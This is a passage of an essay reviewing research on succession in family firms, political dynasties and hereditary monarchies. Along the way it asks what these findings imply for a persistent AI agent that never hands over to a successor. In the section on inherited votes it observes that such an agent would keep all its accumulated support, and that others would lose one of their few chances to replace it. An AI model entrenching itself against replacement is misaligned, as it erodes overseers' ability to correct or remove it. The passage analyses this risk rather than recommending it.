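They also studied retirements, which they identified from firms that stopped paying wages to any owner. Profits fell by 83 per cent, about as much as after a death. An owner who retires can spend years introducing a successor to clients and can still answer questions afterwards, so the loss should have been smaller if the main problem were too little time to pass on knowledge. The similar figures suggest that most of the profit came from the owner's own work, or from clients who wanted that particular doctor or lawyer. Some owners may also have retired because they expected trouble, though profits before retirement showed no sign of it.

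These results provide little evidence about heirs. If an owner's daughter held shares and joined the payroll, the firm would still be paying an owner, so it would not count as a retirement. The results do show how much an owner who never left could keep earning, provided that clients still wanted to deal with that owner.

### Chief executives in hospital

*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) measured how firms' performance changed with the time their chief executives spent in hospital, using records of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. It compared each firm with itself under the same leader. A hospital stay removes a leader temporarily without a hand-off, so no successor's ability or inexperience can affect the result.

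Profitability and investment fell when chief executives were in hospital. The effect was larger at growing firms, at family-controlled firms, for younger chief executives, and in industries that depend on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. An earlier draft of the study, *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2012), found that a chief executive's spending more than 30 days in hospital during a year lowered operating return on assets by about 1 percentage point, as reported by Becker and Hvide.

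A loss of one percentage point is large for firms like those in the Danish succession study, which earned an average of 6.7 per cent. It could understate the loss from a permanent departure, because customers and lenders know that an absent leader is coming back, or overstate it, because a firm that expects its leader back does not hire a replacement. Even so, it shows that running these firms takes something the remaining managers cannot immediately supply.

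*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), a still earlier version, used deaths instead of hospital stays. Firms did worse after the chief executive or one of the chief executive's close relatives died, but not after a board member died. A bereaved chief executive keeps the same knowledge and contacts, so the effect of a relative's death must come from lost time and attention. Some of the damage from a chief executive's own death probably has the same cause.

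### Founders whom firms can do without

Losing a founder can also be good for a firm. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study by Johnson and colleagues of 53 listed American companies where a senior manager had died. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Pérez-González found the same with later data. Investors may have thought the founder had stayed too long, or that the company had become easier to take over.

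Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied startups backed by venture capital, whose investors can push a founder aside. In a simple comparison, startups that replaced a founder did worse, probably because investors step in when a firm is in trouble. To account for this, they used changes in 14 American states to the laws on non-compete agreements, which limit a manager's freedom to join a rival firm. These changes affected the supply of outside executives, and so how easily a startup could replace its founder. Using this method, they found that replacing the founder improved performance.

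The contrast with the Norwegian deaths is probably due to timing and choice. A founder can die when the firm has nobody ready, whereas investors can wait until they have found an experienced executive. A replaced founder can also still explain old decisions to the new leader. If so, some of the loss after a death comes from lack of preparation, and the loss from an ordinary hand-off would be smaller.

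### Heirs who already work in the firm

An heir who has spent years in the firm should be the best prepared successor, because he has watched the founder make decisions and the customers and staff already know him. Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2025) note in *Underperformance in Family Successions* that researchers often expect families to be good at passing on such knowledge and relationships. For this view they cite, among other works, *The family business map*, a 2015 paper by Bennedsen, Fan, Jian and Yeh that includes evidence from successions in Chinese family firms.

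Kustec and colleagues tested the idea with registers covering Norwegian companies, their owners and the owners' relatives. They studied firms where the leader's family held at least 33.4 per cent of the shares, enough to block major decisions under Norwegian law, both before and after the hand-off. They left out firms that the family had sold, because a sale would otherwise look like the appointment of a professional. The average firm had about ten employees and assets of about $1 million. Half were at most 16 years old, so many of the departing leaders were probably founders.

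Kustec and colleagues followed 2,372 firms that changed leaders between 2005 and 2010, from five years before the change to five years after. They compared these firms with 2,580 that did not change leaders until 2011 to 2016, reasoning that firms about to face a succession were a better match than firms with none approaching.

Two-thirds of the new leaders were heirs. Kustec and colleagues count an heir as an insider if he or she worked in the firm or sat on its board three years before the hand-off, and almost three-quarters of the heirs did. Inside sons took over at 38 on average, after up to ten years in the firm, and at least 45 per cent of inside heirs had never had a full-time job anywhere else. Outside sons took over at 35, and fewer than a fifth had ever worked full-time in the family firm.

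The table shows how the firms changed after the hand-off, relative to the comparison group.

| New leader | Hand-offs | Operating return on assets (points) | Employees (per cent) | Total assets (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside heir | 1,170 | −0.4 | −5.5 | −3.9 |
| Outside heir | 419 | +2.1 | +4.8 | +18.8 |
| Professional successor | 783 | +1.3 | +6.2 | +9.0 |

The small fall in returns under inside heirs could be due to chance, but the 2.5-point gap between inside and outside heirs almost certainly is not. Returns rose by 0.2 points under heirs as a whole, 1.1 points less than under professionals. The inside heirs account for all of that shortfall, because outside heirs did at least as well as professionals.

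That gap is uncertain in Norway. When Kustec and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the firms that changed leaders in 2016 as the comparison group, the difference between all heirs and professionals shrank to 0.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between inside and outside heirs was still 1.5 points and statistically significant. The evidence that the two kinds of heir differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that heirs in general do worse.

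When Kustec and colleagues looked only at sons, the gap between insiders and outsiders was 2.2 points, and among first-born sons it was 3.0, so a small family pool does not explain the difference.

Regression to the mean is harder to rule out. Four years before the hand-off, firms that would pass to an inside heir earned 12.2 per cent on their assets, and those that would pass to an outside heir earned 10.2. With the estimated changes added, they earned about 11.8 and 12.3 per cent, so the outsiders' firms barely overtook the insiders'. Returns in the two groups showed no clear trend before the hand-off. Kustec and colleagues also repeated the comparison as if each hand-off had happened three or four years early, and found no significant gap. But in that check the estimated returns of the outsiders' firms fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points shortly before the real hand-off. The fall could be due to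 chance, but if it was real, some of the later gain was a recovery.

### Inherited beliefs or differences in ability

The heirs who had spent the most time with the old leader did worst, which is puzzling if hand-offs hurt performance mainly because knowledge is lost. Kustec and colleagues suggest that inside heirs absorb their parents' beliefs along with their skills. Someone who has seen only one way of running a business may not notice when it stops working. They cite a model by Eric Van den Steen in which people who share beliefs become more efficient at what they already do, but experiment less and collect less information.

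Outside heirs did change more than inside heirs. They replaced more of the staff, especially managers, borrowed more, and expanded the firm. The companies they came from had an average of 23 employees, compared with 8 at the family firms they took over, and held about 14 times the assets. An inside heir may also find it harder to replace managers he has worked beside for ten years, so the promises to employees that Scur and Lemos describe could explain why inside heirs change less, even if both groups hold the same beliefs.

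Outside heirs were still familiar with the business. They grew up in the same families, and the old leader stayed on the board in more than half the firms that passed to an outside son. Children can learn a lot about business at home. Hvide and Oyer (2018), in *Dinner Table Human Capital and Entrepreneurship*, found that men who started a firm in the industry where their father had worked tended to outperform other founders in that industry. The old leader's knowledge may therefore still be valuable, but the Norwegian results suggest that, once an heir has learned what he can at home, a few years at another company are worth more than the same years in the family firm.

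There is some evidence that inside heirs depended on having the old leader available, even after years of working with him. When he had died in the year of the hand-off or the year before, returns fell by 3.2 points under inside heirs and rose by 1.3 points under outside heirs. When he was still alive, returns hardly changed under inside heirs. The evidence is limited, because only 89 inside heirs and 47 outside heirs took over after the old leader had recently died, so the margin of error is wide. Whether a living leader stayed on the board also made little difference.

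The rival explanation is that the ablest children leave for good offers elsewhere and the less able stay. Hvide and Oyer found that founders with higher IQs were less likely to follow their fathers into the same industry, which fits this explanation. Outside heirs in Norway were also more likely than insiders to have a bachelor's degree (33 per cent against 26 per cent) and to have been a chief executive before. But controlling for education, experience as a chief executive or the old leader's place on the board did not close the gap.

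Among sons, returns were 0.65 points higher for each previous outside employer and 0.18 points higher for each year spent outside the firm. Controlling for either measure narrowed the gap by a quarter to a third, and what remained could be due to chance. Kustec and colleagues take this as support for the view that outside experience matters. However, a talented son would also have more employers to choose from, so the result is also consistent with differences in talent.

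The check using deaths does not settle the question either, because it does not test whether the children who left were already more talented. Kustec and colleagues designed it to test whether outside heirs return only when the firm is about to grow, since a leader cannot time his death to suit the market. A better test would use something that sends heirs away regardless of talent, such as a family firm too small to offer a job when the son leaves school.

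Kustec and colleagues argue that the choice between the explanations hardly matters for the families, because outside work is useful either as training or as a sign of ability. It matters more for an AI agent that never hands over to a successor. If inside heirs do worse because they inherit outdated beliefs, an agent that preserved everything the founder knew could preserve those beliefs too. If inside heirs do worse because the abler children left, the results give no reason to expect this problem in an agent.

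## Elected politicians who inherit votes

Politics runs in families more than almost any other occupation, even though politicians need voters to agree before their children can succeed them, while business families can hand over firms they own. *Like Father, Like Son?* (George, 2019) compares occupations using census records from 30 democracies. About 2.2 per cent of people whose father was a legislator became legislators themselves, against 0.02 per cent of everyone else. A politician's child was therefore 110 times as likely as other people to enter the occupation, compared with 53 times for a doctor's child and about 5 times for the average occupation. If voters cared only about good government, weak heirs would lose elections and the gap between founders and heirs would be small.

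George then used data from India to study what heirs do in office. Each member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of the national parliament, represents one constituency for terms of up to five years, with no limit on their number, and has about $1 million a year to spend on local projects. George counts members of parliament (MPs) as heirs if a parent or spouse sat in the national parliament before them, and as founders if a child or spouse won a seat after them. By that definition, heirs made up 0.7 per cent of the Lok Sabha in 1952 and 9.8 per cent in 2014. The Caravan's *The Family Way*, which also counts relatives in other elected bodies and in party posts, puts the 2014 figure at 22 per cent. Some of the politicians George treats as unrelated to a political family probably have such connections.

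### Inheriting ability and inheriting votes

In George's model, politicians pass on both their ability to govern, which regresses to the mean, and their political capital. Political capital means assets such as a known name or a loyal network that win elections but do not improve governing.

Politicians in the model have to work to deliver public services, and the work is easier for able ones. Voters cannot observe ability, so they infer it from what the politician has delivered. This gives a politician who will stand again a reason to work. In a last term that reason disappears, unless the politician has a child who may run. Voters expect an able parent to have an able child, so a good record helps the child win. The wish to leave an office to one's children, called a bequest motive, should therefore make would-be founders work harder.

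Heirs should perform worse in office for two reasons. Inherited votes make it worthwhile for a less able person to stand for election. They also protect a sitting politician from the consequences of neglecting the job, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Suppose two MPs, one an heir and one not, each seek re-election against a single opponent. About 10 per cent of voters back any sitting MP because they recognize the name, and another 5 per cent back the heir because they were loyal to her father. Among the remaining voters, an MP who has delivered services wins 50 per cent and one who has not wins 43 per cent. The unrelated MP gets 55 per cent of the total vote if he delivers and 48.7 per cent if he doesn't, which loses him the seat. The heir gets 57.5 per cent if she delivers and 51.6 per cent if she doesn't. She wins either way, so she has no electoral reason to make the effort.

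Inherited votes can also make an heir work harder. In a constituency that her party nearly always loses, the extra 5 per cent might bring victory within reach and give her a reason to try. Because the model allows either result, George needed data to find out whether heirs work less.

### Three comparisons between Indian villages

George gave each village a wealth rank from 0 to 100, based on the share of households that earn more than 5,000 rupees (about $70) a month, live in a brick house, or own a fridge, a mobile phone or a vehicle. The table shows how the rank changed with each extra year under a founder or an heir, and with an extra standard deviation of those years. The standard deviation measures how much villages typically differ, and is about five years for founders and for heirs, and nearly eight for the two combined.

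| Who represented the village | Source of chance variation | Points per extra year | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Changes to constituency boundaries | +0.3 | +1.5 |
| Heir | Close elections | −2.6 | −12 |
| Founder or heir (dynastic rule overall) | Whether past MPs had a son | −1.6 | −7 |

The two figures in the last row do not match. A loss of 1.6 points a year over nearly eight years comes to about 12 points, which George reports in his results section, but his introduction and conclusion give 7. He wrote this draft as a doctoral student, and the version in his thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (George 2019), describes the same main findings.

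### Heirs who narrowly won

George estimated the effect of heirs using regression discontinuity. He compared villages where an heir narrowly beat an unrelated politician with villages where the heir narrowly lost, using state and national elections since 2003 in which the two were the top candidates. In races decided by less than 5 percentage points, the two kinds of candidate had similar education, criminal records and past election results. The villages had similar public services before the elections.

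Villages were poorer after an heir represented them. In *Good Fathers & Lemon Sons*, a blog post about the study, George says that a village in the middle of its district's wealth ranking would fall to the 38th percentile after one term under an heir. Villages represented by heirs also had fewer schools, health centres and drains, and voters rated heirs 15 percentiles lower than other politicians.

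Some of these effects are too large to take literally. Each year under an heir lowered the share of households in brick houses by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, or almost 20 points over a five-year term. Only about 30 per cent of households in the villages George studied lived in brick houses, and one bad MP is unlikely to reduce that share by two-thirds in five years. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because satellite images also show night-time light growing more slowly where an heir had won. That difference shrinks, and could be due to chance, when George compares only villages in the same subdistrict.

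The comparison of close races may also exaggerate the harm, because an heir who inherits loyal voters and still almost loses is probably a weak politician. George dealt with this by using swings in the popularity of whole parties. Suppose an heir wins by 1 point in a year when her party loses 5 points across the state and her opponent's party gains 4. In a normal year she would have won by 10, so she resembles a typical heir even though her race was close.

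Heirs who would have lost without a swing to their party lowered the wealth rank by 4 points a year, compared with 1.7 for those who would have won anyway. Heirs whose normal margin was close to the median of 9.5 points lowered it by about 0.6 points a year, or 3 points over a five-year term. The figure of −12 therefore applies to electorally weak heirs, and the typical heir does roughly a quarter as much damage.

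Weaker evidence comes from villages that had never had a founder but moved into an heir's constituency when boundaries changed in 2008. Their wealth rank fell by 0.3 points for each year under the heir, which could be due to chance. George notes that the heirs had been in office for only two or three years when the wealth data were collected, too short a time for much difference in housing to appear.

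### How much the inherited votes explain

An heir's vote share tends to be high where the parent's was. The correlation between the two is 0.23, compared with 0.58 between one politician's results in different elections. Some of the parent-heir correlation may come from the constituency's loyalty to a party, so George looked for a case in which the heir stayed the same but the number of inherited voters changed.

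Prem Kumar Dhumal represented Hamirpur, in the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh, and his son Anurag Thakur later took over the seat. During Thakur's first term, the constituency covered the same area as it had under his father. After the boundary changes of 2008, 89 per cent of it had been part of his father's constituency, and the rest contained voters who had no reason to feel indebted to the family.

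Across all heirs, when 10 per cent more of the constituency had once belonged to the parent, the heir's vote share rose by about 1.2 points. The share of local projects that were finished fell by 0.14 points. The typical heir's constituency overlaps the parent's by 60 per cent, so inherited votes would account for a fall of about 0.84 points. Heirs finish 2.4 points fewer projects than unrelated politicians, which is the basis for George's estimate that moral hazard explains about 40 per cent of the gap. The exact fraction is 35 per cent. (His introduction and blog post give a fall of 2.8 points for every 10 per cent of overlap, twenty times the figure in the results. Only the smaller one is consistent with the 40 per cent.)

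The 40 per cent applies only to finished projects, where the gap is small because about 83 per cent of projects get finished anyway. George has no equivalent figure for village wealth. His evidence that heirs do less when they inherit more votes is still the most direct in this literature, because it compares each heir with himself or herself.

George attributes part of the remaining gap to selection. Sons-in-law were 4.4 points more likely than sons to finish a project. Among heirs with the same number of siblings, each additional brother raised the chance of finishing by 0.4 points. Both results are what we would expect if having few candidates in the family limits the choice of heir, and they resemble the results for sons-in-law in Japanese firms. But a son-in-law usually has a different surname and may inherit fewer loyal voters, so he may also have more reason to work. George says he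 has no definitive test of selection.

The evidence that children inherit political capital is therefore stronger than the evidence on ability, which George does not measure in either generation. He also can't say which part of the political capital matters most. Heirs have an electoral advantage of about 2.4 points, and film stars and cricketers who enter politics have one of about 2.1, though the second figure could be due to chance. The heirs' advantage may come from a famous name alone, or from their parents' organization and contacts.

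### Founders who have a son

Founders are harder to study because most heirs stand in their parent's constituency, so both have represented the same villages. George again used boundary changes, which had moved some of the villages Dhumal represented to a neighbouring constituency before his son entered politics, so the son never represented them. George compared villages like these with others in their new constituency that had never had an MP from a political family.

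The founders' villages were slightly richer and had better public services. Changing constituency did not in itself affect wealth. But George identifies founders with hindsight, as politicians whose relatives later won a seat. An unusually able MP, or one who served during good harvests, may have found it easier to launch a child's career, so the 1.5-point gain could reflect talent or luck.

He tested whether the hope of founding a dynasty changes behaviour by comparing MPs who had a son with MPs who had the same number of children but only daughters. Women make up only 9 per cent of candidates in India, so a politician with no son is much less likely to have a child follow him into politics. MPs with a son were about twice as likely to found a dynasty, though the chance rose only from 1.5 to just over 3 per cent.

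MPs with a son were 2 percentage points more likely to finish local projects. They were also 6 points more likely to hold the quarterly meetings at which they are supposed to check on local officials. Only 39 per cent of these meetings take place. Voters rated MPs with a son slightly higher, and George found no sign that they bought more votes. When he compared MPs by the sex of their first-born child instead, for which he had less data, the differences were in the same direction, but only the one in voters' ratings was clearly larger than chance would produce.

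A rise of less than 2 points in the chance of a dynasty is a surprisingly small reason for politicians to work harder, but the difference was about 4 points for MPs born before 1950, whose children have had time to enter politics. Many more politicians probably hope for a successor than get one. The finding is important for a persistent AI agent because politicians in the model stop working in their last term if nobody will follow them, and a persistent agent has no last term.

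### Gains under the parent and losses under the child

George's third comparison covers both founders and heirs. Villages whose past MPs had sons were more likely to have a founder and then an heir, so he used the number of years under an MP with a son as an instrumental variable for years of dynastic rule. This produced the overall loss in the table.

In the first three decades after independence in 1947, while the founders' generation was in office, places with such MPs developed faster than places whose MPs had only daughters. They then fell behind, in what George calls a "reversal of fortune". The largest losses came between 1989 and 2009, when most heirs entered politics, and by 2011 these places were poorer and had fewer public services.

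The timing is his best reply to the objection that villages with such MPs may differ in some other way. A local preference for sons, for example, would probably help or harm a village throughout, so it would not explain an early gain followed by a loss. Strongholds of India's Communist parties, which have strong norms against dynasties, had neither a gain nor a loss. Communist areas differ from the rest of the country in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

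The size of the overall loss is much less certain. A year under an MP with a son added only 0.06 years of dynastic rule, so the method multiplies the effect of having such an MP by about 17. If MPs with sons lowered a village's wealth rank by 0.1 points a year in any way other than through dynastic rule, that would account for the whole estimated loss. A plain comparison finds no relationship between dynastic rule and village wealth. George attributes this to political families tending to arise in richer places, which hides the damage they do.

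George's estimates for founders and heirs can be checked against his overall estimate, a loss of 1.6 points for each year of dynastic rule. Villages that have had a political dynasty spent an average of 7.4 years under founders and 8.4 under heirs. If they gained 0.3 points a year under founders and lost 2.6 a year under heirs, they would have lost about 20 points in all, or 1.2 a year. That is fairly close to 1.6, and George finds the agreement reassuring. But with the typical heir's loss of 0.6 points a year, the total is only about 3 points, or 0.2 a year.

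The overall estimate is therefore plausible only if most of the heirs it is based on were as weak as those in close races. They may have been, since the method, like that of the Danish study of firms, picks out politicians who followed a parent because they were sons. If they were typical heirs, the estimate of the overall loss is several times too large. It would still take about two years under a founder to make up for each year under an heir.

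### Time in office and a family's later chances

Members of political families may win elections because they share talent or ambition, in which case one member's time in office would not improve a relative's chances. *Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2009) tests this on members of the United States Congress since 1789, about 9 per cent of whom had a relative who entered Congress before them. It separates the traits that politicians pass on regardless of career from the advantage that a term in office gives their relatives.

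Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder compared members of the US Congress who barely won their first re-election with members who barely lost it. The two groups should have had similar family traits, but serving more than one term doubled the chance that a relative would later enter Congress. They confirmed the finding with a second test, which predicted each member's re-election from the re-election rate of other members of the same party in the same state and year. That rate reflects the party's fortunes more than the candidate's talents. In Argentina, a lottery decided how long members of the 1983 Congress would serve, and Rossi found that those with longer tenure were more likely to have a relative in a later Congress.

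Some of Dal Bó and colleagues' findings point to political capital, though they did not measure how well the relatives governed. Members with a relative in an earlier Congress were less likely than others to have held public office before, which does not suggest that their upbringing had given them a vocation for public service. They more often represented the state where they were born, where a family's name and contacts would be most useful. They were also less common where the parties competed closely, perhaps because a party that is sure of winning risks little by favouring its friends.

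The advantage may be smaller once the relative is in office. *U.S. political dynasties self-perpetuating, study says*, a news report extracted by History News Network, cites experts who say that relatives of long-serving American politicians find it easier to win office but not necessarily to keep it or rise higher. If so, American voters may correct some of their mistakes after a term or two.

### Political families in Pakistan and the Philippines

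Research on Pakistan suggests a different reason for poor results. Mirza, Malik and Platteau (2025) collected a century of data on the families of election winners and their main opponents in Punjab, the largest province, for *Entrenched Political Dynasties and Development Under Competitive Clientelism*. They compared close elections and found that development was worse under politicians from historic families, whose influence dates back to British rule, than under other politicians.

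An earlier version of the study, *Entrenched Political Dynasties and Development Under Competitive Clientelism* (Malik, Mirza and Platteau, 2021), used night-time light to measure development after the elections of 2002, 2008 and 2013. Politicians from entrenched dynasties did worse than others when they won narrowly, but not when they won comfortably. Moral hazard should produce the opposite pattern, because politicians with safe seats risk the least by neglecting their constituencies.

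Malik and colleagues explain the result with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a ruling group may deliberately hold back development. A landowner who controls his tenants' votes might oppose a new road because the trade it brings would create richer, more independent rivals. He would have no reason to oppose it if his power were completely secure, and would risk losing power by doing so if he faced strong competition. Dynasts who are somewhat threatened would therefore do the most harm, because their effort would go into protecting their position.

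In India, too, heirs with safer seats did less damage. George interprets this as selection, because only a weak heir struggles despite inherited votes. His evidence from boundary changes supports the view that inherited votes reduce effort, since the same heir finished fewer projects with more inherited voters. The two explanations may apply to different places. Pakistan's historic families are mostly landlords or keepers of religious shrines, whose dependants look to them for protection. The landlord's choice between prosperity and control may be less common in Indian constituencies.

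A study of Pakistan's 2010 floods is also consistent with lower effort by dynastic politicians. *Do political dynasties hinder development?*, an IGC research summary, reports that development spending was 10.9 per cent lower in flooded areas with dynastic politicians than in areas with neither floods nor dynasts. That comparison combines the effects of the flood and the politician, but Malik and colleagues report that spending fell more in flooded areas with dynasts than in flooded areas without them.

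Power can also spread through a family within a single generation. Dulay and Go, in *When running for office runs in the family*, studied mayors in the Philippines whose relatives held other offices at the same time. Using close elections, they found that these mayors' governments spent more. A relative in another office is less likely than a rival to block the mayor's plans. The extra spending did not speed up growth or reduce poverty. *Interrogating the links between dynasties and development in the Philippines* describes the link between dynasties and poverty as well documented, but Dulay and Go did not show that this kind of dynasty does harm.

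### Arguments that dynasties do no harm

Political families sometimes defend themselves by comparing their name to a brand. George quotes Sukhbir Singh Badal, an Indian politician from such a family, who says the system runs on credibility and asks why people buy a BMW instead of an unknown new car. There is some theoretical support for this, since a family that expects to stay in politics for generations loses more from a bad term than a politician who will retire after it. George's results for MPs with sons are consistent with this theory. But much of the evidence for a lasting benefit comes from hereditary monarchs, who do not need to win elections.

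Malik and colleagues cite work on the Philippines in which villages divided among many family networks received more public services than less divided villages. A politician can win the support of one large group by doing favours for its leader, but when voters belong to many small groups it is cheaper to build something everyone can use. Relatives may also be more reliable campaigners than party workers, who can defect to another candidate or pocket the campaign money.

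Dynastic politics may have benefits that measures of wealth miss. According to a review by Abbasi (2016), *Democratic Dynasties*, a 2016 book on India edited by the political scientist Kanchan Chandra, argues that dynastic politics reinforces some aspects of democracy while violating others. Heirs could strengthen democracy in some ways even if they leave villages poorer.

Most of the evidence that heirs do harm comes from close elections, and it is stronger in some places than in others. George's estimate for typical heirs and the Pakistani result for comfortable winners both suggest that studies of narrow victories overstate the damage. None of these studies shows that heirs govern better than unrelated politicians.

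### Keeping office while performing worse

In George's data, unrelated politicians whom voters rated highly received many more votes at the next election, but heirs' results hardly depended on their ratings. An heir who neglected the constituency could therefore expect almost as many votes as one who worked hard for it.

When an heir runs a firm badly, the firm loses money, most of which belongs to the family. The estimates for Denmark suggest that heirs' firms also went bankrupt more often. When an elected heir governs badly, the villagers bear most of the harm, and the family can keep the seat and its benefits. Business families that perform badly eventually tend to have less to pass on, but a political family's advantage can survive poor results because it depends more on voters' loyalty than on how well the family governs.

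Survival is therefore weaker evidence of competence in politics than in business. A firm that reaches the third generation has at least stayed solvent, while a family that has held a constituency for three generations may just have had the most loyal voters. In the American data, one narrow re-election doubled a family's chances of holding office later, so such loyalty, or something like it, can begin with luck.

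Hand-offs do reduce this advantage. If the correlations in votes are a fair guide, an heir keeps about 40 per cent of the parent's personal support among voters. A leader who never handed over would keep all of it and could add to it in every term. An AI agent in that position would avoid the loss of ability at each hand-off, but others would also lose one of their few chances to replace it.

George proposes weakening inherited votes by barring heirs from standing in a parent's former constituency. Much of their advantage is local, so they would have to win over voters with no loyalty to the family. The Philippine Senate was considering such limits when he wrote. Heirs could still inherit ability and a famous name, and a parent who hoped to see a child in parliament would still have a reason to govern well.

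## Hereditary monarchs and limits on their power

An elected heir still has to win votes, but for centuries most European monarchs inherited the throne under fixed rules. Because they weren't chosen for their ability, they are useful for studying succession. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer used records of 339 monarchs in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800 to estimate how much a ruler's ability mattered.

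### Grading the kings

The grades come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT who turned to history in the early twentieth century. Using reference works and national histories, he rated 123 of the rulers as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He also gave each reign one of three grades for how the state fared, covering its finances, trade, farming, army, borders, and law and order.

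Ottinger and Voigtländer found that, among rulers of the same state, one standard deviation more ability, a little less than one step on Woods's scale, was associated with a performance grade 0.62 standard deviations higher. But Woods awarded both grades, and he may have overrated the intelligence of kings whose countries prospered. Their *Supplement to History's Masters* reports that a research assistant graded 171 of the rulers from encyclopedias without using Woods's work. The assistant agreed with him on 98 and reached the opposite verdict on 20, though the encyclopedias may repeat the same prejudices.

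They therefore also measured the change in a state's land area and urban population during each reign, neither of which depends on a historian's opinion. Each additional standard deviation of ability went with about 11 per cent more land and 10 per cent more city-dwellers. These comparisons still can't show that able kings caused the success, since a state's success may have made its king look able.

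### Carlos II and the coefficient of inbreeding

Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding, measured from family trees, as a source of chance differences in rulers' ability. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in per cent, that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings. A high coefficient makes a child more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, which can impair both body and mind.

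Europe's ruling families often married relatives, and the pope usually exempted Catholic monarchs from the Church's ban on cousin marriage. The families don't seem to have known that such marriages could harm health. Ottinger and Voigtländer asked six historians of European monarchy, and none had come across evidence that the nobility knew of the harm.

Carlos II of Spain had the highest inbreeding coefficient in the data, 25.36. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 of that, and marriages between relatives in earlier generations account for the rest. He did not speak until he was 4 or walk until he was 8. He became king at 4, and his mother governed at first. Woods called him an "imbecile" and described his reign as a time of poverty, hunger and disorder. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Woods thought him efficient and well balanced,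 and Spain's finances, trade and farming improved under him.

A comparison of two kings from different dynasties is weak evidence, so the main analysis uses all 238 rulers whose ability, ancestry and state's performance are known, none of them from Turkey. One standard deviation of inbreeding is about 4 points, roughly two-thirds of the difference between a child of unrelated parents and a child of first cousins. An increase of that size lowered a ruler's ability by 0.31 standard deviations and the state's performance by 0.25. If inbreeding harmed the state only through the ruler's ability, then a one standard deviation increase in ability improved the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations (0.25 divided by 0.31).

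The table shows the results for all three outcomes. The last column uses only the part of inbreeding that came from earlier generations.

| Outcome | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability, plain comparison | More ability, estimated from inbreeding | More ability, estimated from earlier generations' inbreeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State performance (standard deviations) | −0.25 | +0.62 | +0.80 | +0.82 |
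| Land area (per cent) | −5 | +11 | +16 | +21 |
| Urban population (per cent) | −4 | +10 | +14 | +20 |

For land and cities, the first column is the hardest to dispute because it doesn't depend on any historian's opinion of the king. The estimates in the fourth column are larger than the plain comparison. Ottinger and Voigtländer suggest that Woods graded inbred rulers too generously because he believed that marriage within successful dynasties concentrated talent. Random errors in his grades would also make the plain comparison too low.

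### Inbreeding that the parents did not choose

The method fails if royal couples married relatives for reasons connected with the state's prospects. For example, a king with an empty treasury might marry his niece because no foreign princess would marry him. Their son would be more inbred as a result, and he would also inherit a poor country. The method would then wrongly attribute the effects of his father's debts to the son's ability.

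To deal with this, Ottinger and Voigtländer subtracted the inbreeding due directly to the parents' own relationship. For Carlos II that leaves 12.86 points, which had built up over generations of marriages between cousins and between uncles and nieces. His father could hardly have had a reason to choose this "hidden" part, because nobody could measure it before the 1920s. With only this part counted, the estimates barely changed for state performance and rose somewhat for land and cities. They also held with a control for how closely the parents were related, but those estimates are less reliable because hidden inbreeding then predicts ability only weakly.

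The hidden part still depends partly on the parents' choice, because anyone who picks a bride also picks her ancestors. But any distortion would have to come through those more distant ancestors. Ottinger and Voigtländer also found that a state's results in one reign predicted neither the next ruler's ability nor the results of the next reign, which counts against the story of the king with the empty treasury.

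Another concern is that inbreeding may have damaged more than rulers' intelligence. More inbred monarchs were less emotionally stable, for example, but the estimate of 0.8 barely changed when Ottinger and Voigtländer controlled for temperament. In an exploratory calculation, intelligence accounted for about three-quarters of the harm inbreeding did to the state, and physical traits such as height and strength for almost none.

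The harm came mainly from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is better evidence that impaired kings do damage than that brilliant ones bring benefits. It also doesn't show how much ability an ordinary business family loses at each succession, since few such families intermarry so closely.

### What able rulers gained

Capable monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and lost a smaller share of their battles. They gained urban population almost entirely by acquiring cities, and cities within their old borders showed no sign of faster growth. Some of what Woods counted as success therefore came at a neighbour's expense. Leaving out land that rulers might have taken from other states in the sample does not weaken the result, but the people of a conquered city may have benefited little.

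Income is a better guide to how subjects fared. In six countries with yearly estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability raised annual growth in income per person by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly the average growth rate over the period. Ottinger and Voigtländer treat this result as exploratory because economic historians have to reconstruct medieval incomes from wages, prices and many assumptions.

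These results mostly compare heirs with other heirs, so they show that it matters which heir a country gets, but not how much worse heirs are than founders. George found that places in India did better under a dynasty's founder and worse under the descendants. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore consider founders, since later members of a royal dynasty might be both more inbred and worse rulers for reasons unrelated to inbreeding, such as complacency.

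To check whether a general decline within dynasties explained the main result, the study compared rulers at the same position in different dynasties. The third Bourbon king of Spain, for example, was compared with the third rulers of other families. The effect of ability on state performance was 0.89 standard deviations, against 0.84 without this adjustment. Counting positions across all the countries a dynasty ruled, which makes Carlos III the eighth Bourbon, reduced the effect to 0.58. That lower figure is uncertain because inbreeding predicts ability only weakly in this version. A general decline is therefore unlikely to explain the main result, but the check does not estimate the gap between founders and heirs among monarchs.

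### Rulers who had to answer to a parliament

Ottinger and Voigtländer then asked whether an incapable king did less harm when others could stop him. For each year they scored the limits on a monarch's power from 1 to 7, with higher scores for tighter limits. England's score fell from 5 to 1 after Charles I dissolved parliament in 1629 and began to raise money without it. It rose again after 1640, when a new parliament passed a law that it could not be dissolved without its consent. They counted a ruler as constrained if the score averaged above 4 from ten to five years before the reign, so that the ruler's own conduct could not affect it.

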